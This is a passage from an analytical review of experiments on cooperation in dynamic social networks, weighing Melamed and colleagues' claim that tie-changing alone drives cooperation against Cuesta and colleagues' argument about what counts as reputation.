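| Dynamic, in all three reputation conditions | close to 100% after two or three rounds if players could change ties in every round |
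| Static, one choice for all partners | lower, but higher in clustered than in random networks |
| Static, a separate choice for each partner | as high as in dynamic networks |

Players used reputations to choose partners, but they cooperated no more with reputations than without them. Supplemental conditions confirmed that reputation had no effect on cooperation. Melamed and colleagues conclude that cooperation levels are "driven purely by dynamics".

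This surprised them, according to Crane. Melamed suggested that earlier studies might have found an effect because they were smaller and mostly used students. But Gallo and Yan also recruited Americans online, and in their experiment cooperation almost doubled when players could see everyone's record.

The last row of the table counts against the phrase "purely by dynamics". When players choose separately for each partner, Anna can punish Ben alone without cutting her tie to him, and static networks then do as well as dynamic ones. Players seem to need some way to punish one partner without harming the others, and changing ties is only one way to do that.

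That result did not hold up in a later experiment by the same three researchers. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, used the same payoffs and let players choose separately for each partner throughout. When players had no information about possible partners, cooperation in the last three of 12 rounds was 70% in static networks and 92% in dynamic ones. The participants were students in a laboratory who could change a tie only after every third round. Corten and colleagues' players also chose separately for each partner, but their groups cooperated only about 28 to 50% of the time late in the game, so separate choices evidently don't guarantee high cooperation in fixed networks.

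### How many people took part

The abstract gives a total of 2,675 participants. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Northwestern University's short summary of the paper, mentions 1,979 people in 16 conditions, and Crane mentions 810 people, some of whom played several games.

The figures are consistent if the two larger ones count a person once for each game played. On that reading, 810 people filled 2,675 places, an average of 3.3 games each. With 25 players per game, 1,979 places would fill about 79 games, or five per condition. The other 696 places may belong to the supplemental conditions. This would fit the University of South Carolina's final report to the US Army Research Office, which funded the work. In that report, *The Social Structural Foundations of Reputation, Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior* (2019), Simpson describes two large web-based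 experiments.

If so, the experiment contains less independent evidence than the total suggests, because a person is likely to behave similarly from one game to the next. Experience may also have raised cooperation. In Harrell and colleagues' experiment, each group played three games in a row, and the odds of cooperating were about 2.6 times as high in the third game as in the first, after adjusting for other factors. People who had already played might well have started their next game cooperating at a high level.

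### The letter's objection

Cuesta and colleagues agree with Melamed and colleagues about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether one condition should be called "no reputation". In all conditions, players knew each partner's last action when choosing whether to cooperate and whether to cut a tie. The "no reputation" condition withheld only information about people who were not yet partners.

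In their letter, Cuesta and colleagues argue that this was enough to make people cooperate. They had found in their own experiment in Madrid that most players cut ties with defectors, and they infer that players expect this when deciding whether to cooperate. A player who sees that a partner has defected also has good reason to try a stranger instead, even one they know nothing about. Cuesta and colleagues therefore count knowledge of a partner's last action as reputation. They predict that cooperation would have declined, as it did in Madrid, if Melamed and colleagues had withheld that information too.

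The payoffs support the first part of this argument. Suppose Ben has four partners and everyone cooperates, which earns him 200 units per round. If he defects against all four, he saves the 200 units that cooperation would have cost him. But if all four leave and he can gain only one new partner per round, he has one partner in the next round, then two, then three, then four. Over those rounds he misses out on six partnerships worth 50 units each, a loss of 300 units. Defecting in every round is no better, because he would soon have only one partner at a time and earn 100 units per round.

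Ben would therefore lose by defecting even if strangers knew nothing about him and always accepted his proposals. If he also received proposals from others and gained two partners per round, he would be short of only two partnerships and would gain 100 units by defecting. In this game, warning strangers matters most when lost partners are easy to replace. In Madrid, players could propose up to five new ties per round, so records may have mattered more there.

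The prediction that cooperation would have declined without any information is plausible but untested. In Madrid, cooperators lost nothing from a tie to a defector, but in the game used by Melamed and colleagues they lost 50 units per round. Players who knew only their total earnings would have noticed these losses but not who caused them. They might have defected against everyone or cut ties at random, either of which would have hurt cooperators. Cooperation could have fallen faster than in Madrid, but only an experiment with these payoffs could show this.

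### Why direct reciprocity is the best answer

The best answer to the letter is that Anna's response to how Ben treated her is direct reciprocity, not reputation. If it counts as reputation, so does everything that happens between two players who can recognise each other. The claim that cooperation requires reputation would then mean little more than that people need to know what their partners do, which Melamed and colleagues never denied. They define dynamics as cutting ties to noncooperators and forming new ties irrespective of reputational information, and players can't cut ties to noncooperators without knowing which partners failed to cooperate.

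The same researchers had already explained their wording in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017). They withheld the reputations of possible partners to isolate the effect of changing ties, and called the resulting networks "reputation-free". They acknowledged that such networks are less realistic. They found that being able to change ties promoted cooperation only among people with a prosocial orientation, who care about others' earnings as well as their own.

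The narrower meaning of reputation is more useful in this dispute because it separates two mechanisms that require different information. Two other papers, however, use the term more as the letter does. *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* defines reputational knowledge as what people know about others' past actions, which includes the actions of current partners. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025), a simulation study, distinguishes "direct" reputation from an "indirect" kind that combines information from common neighbours.

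Even on the narrower meaning, the label "no reputation" is doubtful when players made one choice for all their partners. Ben then treated everyone else as he treated Anna, so she knew how he treated others without being told. This gave her no reason to distrust him beyond her own experience, but the experiment could not separate her response to how he treated her from her response to how he treated others.

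New partners pose a more serious problem. Suppose Anna and Dan form a tie at the end of round 5. If the screen in round 6 showed Anna what Dan had done in round 5 against other people, she had third-party information about him before their first game. The letter says that players knew the last action of "each of their partners", but not whether this included new partners. If it did, the condition contained a small amount of reputation in the narrower sense. Otherwise, direct reciprocity and the ability to change ties were enough for almost full cooperation.

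Cuesta and colleagues circulated the letter as a preprint in March 2018. It seems never to have appeared in a journal, and Melamed and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In December 2018, Harrell and colleagues again wrote that dynamic networks promote cooperation even when reputations are not available. They cited the Madrid experiment as evidence that reputation also promotes cooperation, but did not mention the letter. Simpson did not mention it either in the final report of February 2019, which repeats that dynamic networks yield very high cooperation "even without reputational knowledge".

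### What a condition without reputation has to hide

The information an experimenter needs to hide depends on the question. An experimenter testing whether third-party information matters should let players know what each partner has done to them, but not what anyone has done to others. A new partner should appear without a history. Players should also choose separately for each partner, so that Ben can treat Anna and Carla differently and Anna learns only how he treats her.

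The experimenter must also hide the partners' separate actions to test whether cooperation survives without any information about individuals. The Madrid condition without records hid these, but players could still work out from their payoff how many partners had cooperated. If all or none had, the player knew what each partner did. With four partners, this happens in one round out of eight if each cooperates half the time, and in about two-thirds of rounds if each cooperates 90% of the time.

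In Madrid this probably made little difference after the first few rounds. Players without records ended up with about 18 partners, of whom only a fifth cooperated, so they could work out every partner's action from their payoffs only about 2% of the time. In a more cooperative group with fewer ties, players would often know that a particular partner had cooperated, so hiding individual behaviour without also hiding payoffs would be much harder.

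The missing experiment would compare three conditions with the same payoffs and the same rules for changing ties. In the first, players would know only their total payoff; in the second, what each partner had done to them; and in the third, also what possible partners had done to others. Comparing the first two would show the effect of being able to respond to individual partners, and comparing the last two the effect of reputation. The Madrid experiment compared the first condition with something like the third, while Melamed and colleagues compared versions of the last two.

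Results from different experiments cannot replace this comparison. When players saw only their partners' records, cooperation was about 30% in Gallo and Yan's experiment but close to 100% in that of Melamed and colleagues. These results are a problem for both sides. In Gallo and Yan's groups, neither the power to change ties nor knowledge of partners' records, which the letter calls a strong incentive to cooperate, was enough to produce high cooperation. Gallo and Yan used different payoffs and smaller groups, so we cannot tell which difference was decisive.

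### The ceiling problem

If nearly everyone cooperates without reputation, reputation cannot raise cooperation much further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation without reputation is 70% in round 1, 85% in round 2 and 100% in the remaining 14 rounds. The average is 97.2%, so even if reputation made everyone cooperate from the start, it would add less than 3 percentage points. The letter describes a similar course for networks in which players could change ties in every round.

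Finding no difference between the reputation conditions in such networks is therefore weak evidence about whether reputation can raise cooperation. Reputation might still help if the game were harder, if changing ties took longer or if players sometimes made mistakes.

The ceiling does not weaken Melamed and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation can be high without third-party reputation. Almost everyone cooperated in dynamic networks without information about possible partners, as one would expect if such information were unnecessary. But the result does not support the claim that reputation has no effect on cooperation.

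The later experiment by Harrell and colleagues left slightly more room for reputation to have an effect. It involved 334 students in 20 groups of 12 to 24. Each group played 12 rounds in a static network, 12 in a dynamic one and 12 in a mixed one, in which about half the ties could change. In half the groups, players who replaced a partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated so far. The table shows average cooperation in the last three rounds of each game.

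| Network | No records of possible partners | Records of possible partners | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 92% | 98% | 6 |
| Mixed | 86% | 90% | 4 |
| Static | 70% | 73% | 3 |

In dynamic networks, records cut defection by three-quarters, from 8% to 2%, but raised cooperation by only 6 points. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1 to 11 points. Harrell and colleagues conclude that reputation promoted cooperation across the three kinds of network (p = 0.01). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that dynamics alone drive cooperation.

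But nobody saw records in static networks, because players could not choose new partners there. The groups assigned to the reputation condition still cooperated 3 points more. They may have kept up habits from the other two games, or they may have been more cooperative by chance. If the same 3 points are part of the difference in the other networks, records added only 3 points in dynamic networks and 1 in mixed ones. The difference did not vary significantly between the three kinds of network (p = 0.82), so the experiment doesn't show that seeing records raised cooperation. Comparing only groups that played the static game first would help, since they could not yet have formed habits in the other games.

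Cooperation fell over the 12 rounds in static networks and rose in dynamic and mixed ones. It rose mainly after players had a chance to change ties, even between partners who could not leave each other. Players whom a partner had just dropped also had about 2.8 times the odds of cooperating in the next round. This suggests that people respond to losing a partner, and not only to the damage that defection does to their record.

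An experimenter can avoid the ceiling by making cooperation less attractive, so that perhaps half of the choices are cooperative without reputation. Reputation could then raise cooperation, and cooperation could decay in its absence. In the existing design, the first round is the most informative because cooperation had not yet reached its maximum.

### Reputation as required but not promoting

Cuesta and colleagues end their letter with the broader claim that cooperation needs reputation to be stable, but that reputation "does not especially promote it when comparing different reputation conditions". The last five words are an important restriction, because comparing some information with none could still show a large increase in cooperation. It did in Madrid, where Cuesta and colleagues concluded that "it is reputation what really fosters cooperation".

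For support, the letter cites the Madrid experiment, Gallo and Yan, Corten and colleagues, and Melamed and colleagues. The table shows how well each fits the claim.

| Experiment | Starting level | Trend | Average | Amount of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues, Madrid | Fits: similar with no record and with one action | Fits: decline without records, none with them | Doubled with one action, mostly because cooperation did not decline | Mostly fits: three and five actions had similar effects |
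| Gallo and Yan | Probably contradicts: seems higher when players saw everyone's record | Little support: roughly steady in both conditions | Contradicts: almost twice as high with everyone's record | Contradicts: it mattered whose records players saw |
| Corten and colleagues | Fits: no higher in first encounters | No support: no clear difference late in the game | Fits: about the same | Fits, but the experiment could have missed a gain of 10 points |
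| Melamed and colleagues | Unclear | No support: cooperation rose quickly in every dynamic condition | Uninformative because of the ceiling | Uninformative because of the ceiling |

Only the Madrid experiment fits both halves of the claim. It is also the only one of the four with a condition in which players knew nothing about individual partners, which is needed to test whether cooperation can be stable without such information. But that evidence comes from five groups playing a game in which players lost nothing through ties to defectors. "Required" is therefore too strong, especially since donors in Bolton and colleagues' helping game helped 75% of the time without any records when helping cost little.

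Corten and colleagues' experiment fits the second half of the claim but does not support the first, because third-party information had no detectable benefit of either kind.

The letter by Cuesta and colleagues treats the equally high cooperation in all of Melamed and colleagues' reputation conditions as evidence that additional reputation has little effect. But because of the ceiling effect, the comparison cannot show this, nor can Melamed and colleagues use it to show that reputation has no effect.

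Gallo and Yan's results are the hardest to reconcile with the letter. Cooperation almost doubled between two of their conditions, and in both, players could see their current partners' past actions. If that counts as reputation, as Cuesta and colleagues insist, then both conditions had reputation, and by their account cooperation should not have differed so much. They could avoid the contradiction by counting only information about possible partners as reputation. The condition with less information would then have no reputation, but neither would the condition that Melamed and colleagues labelled that way, and the letter's main objection would fail.
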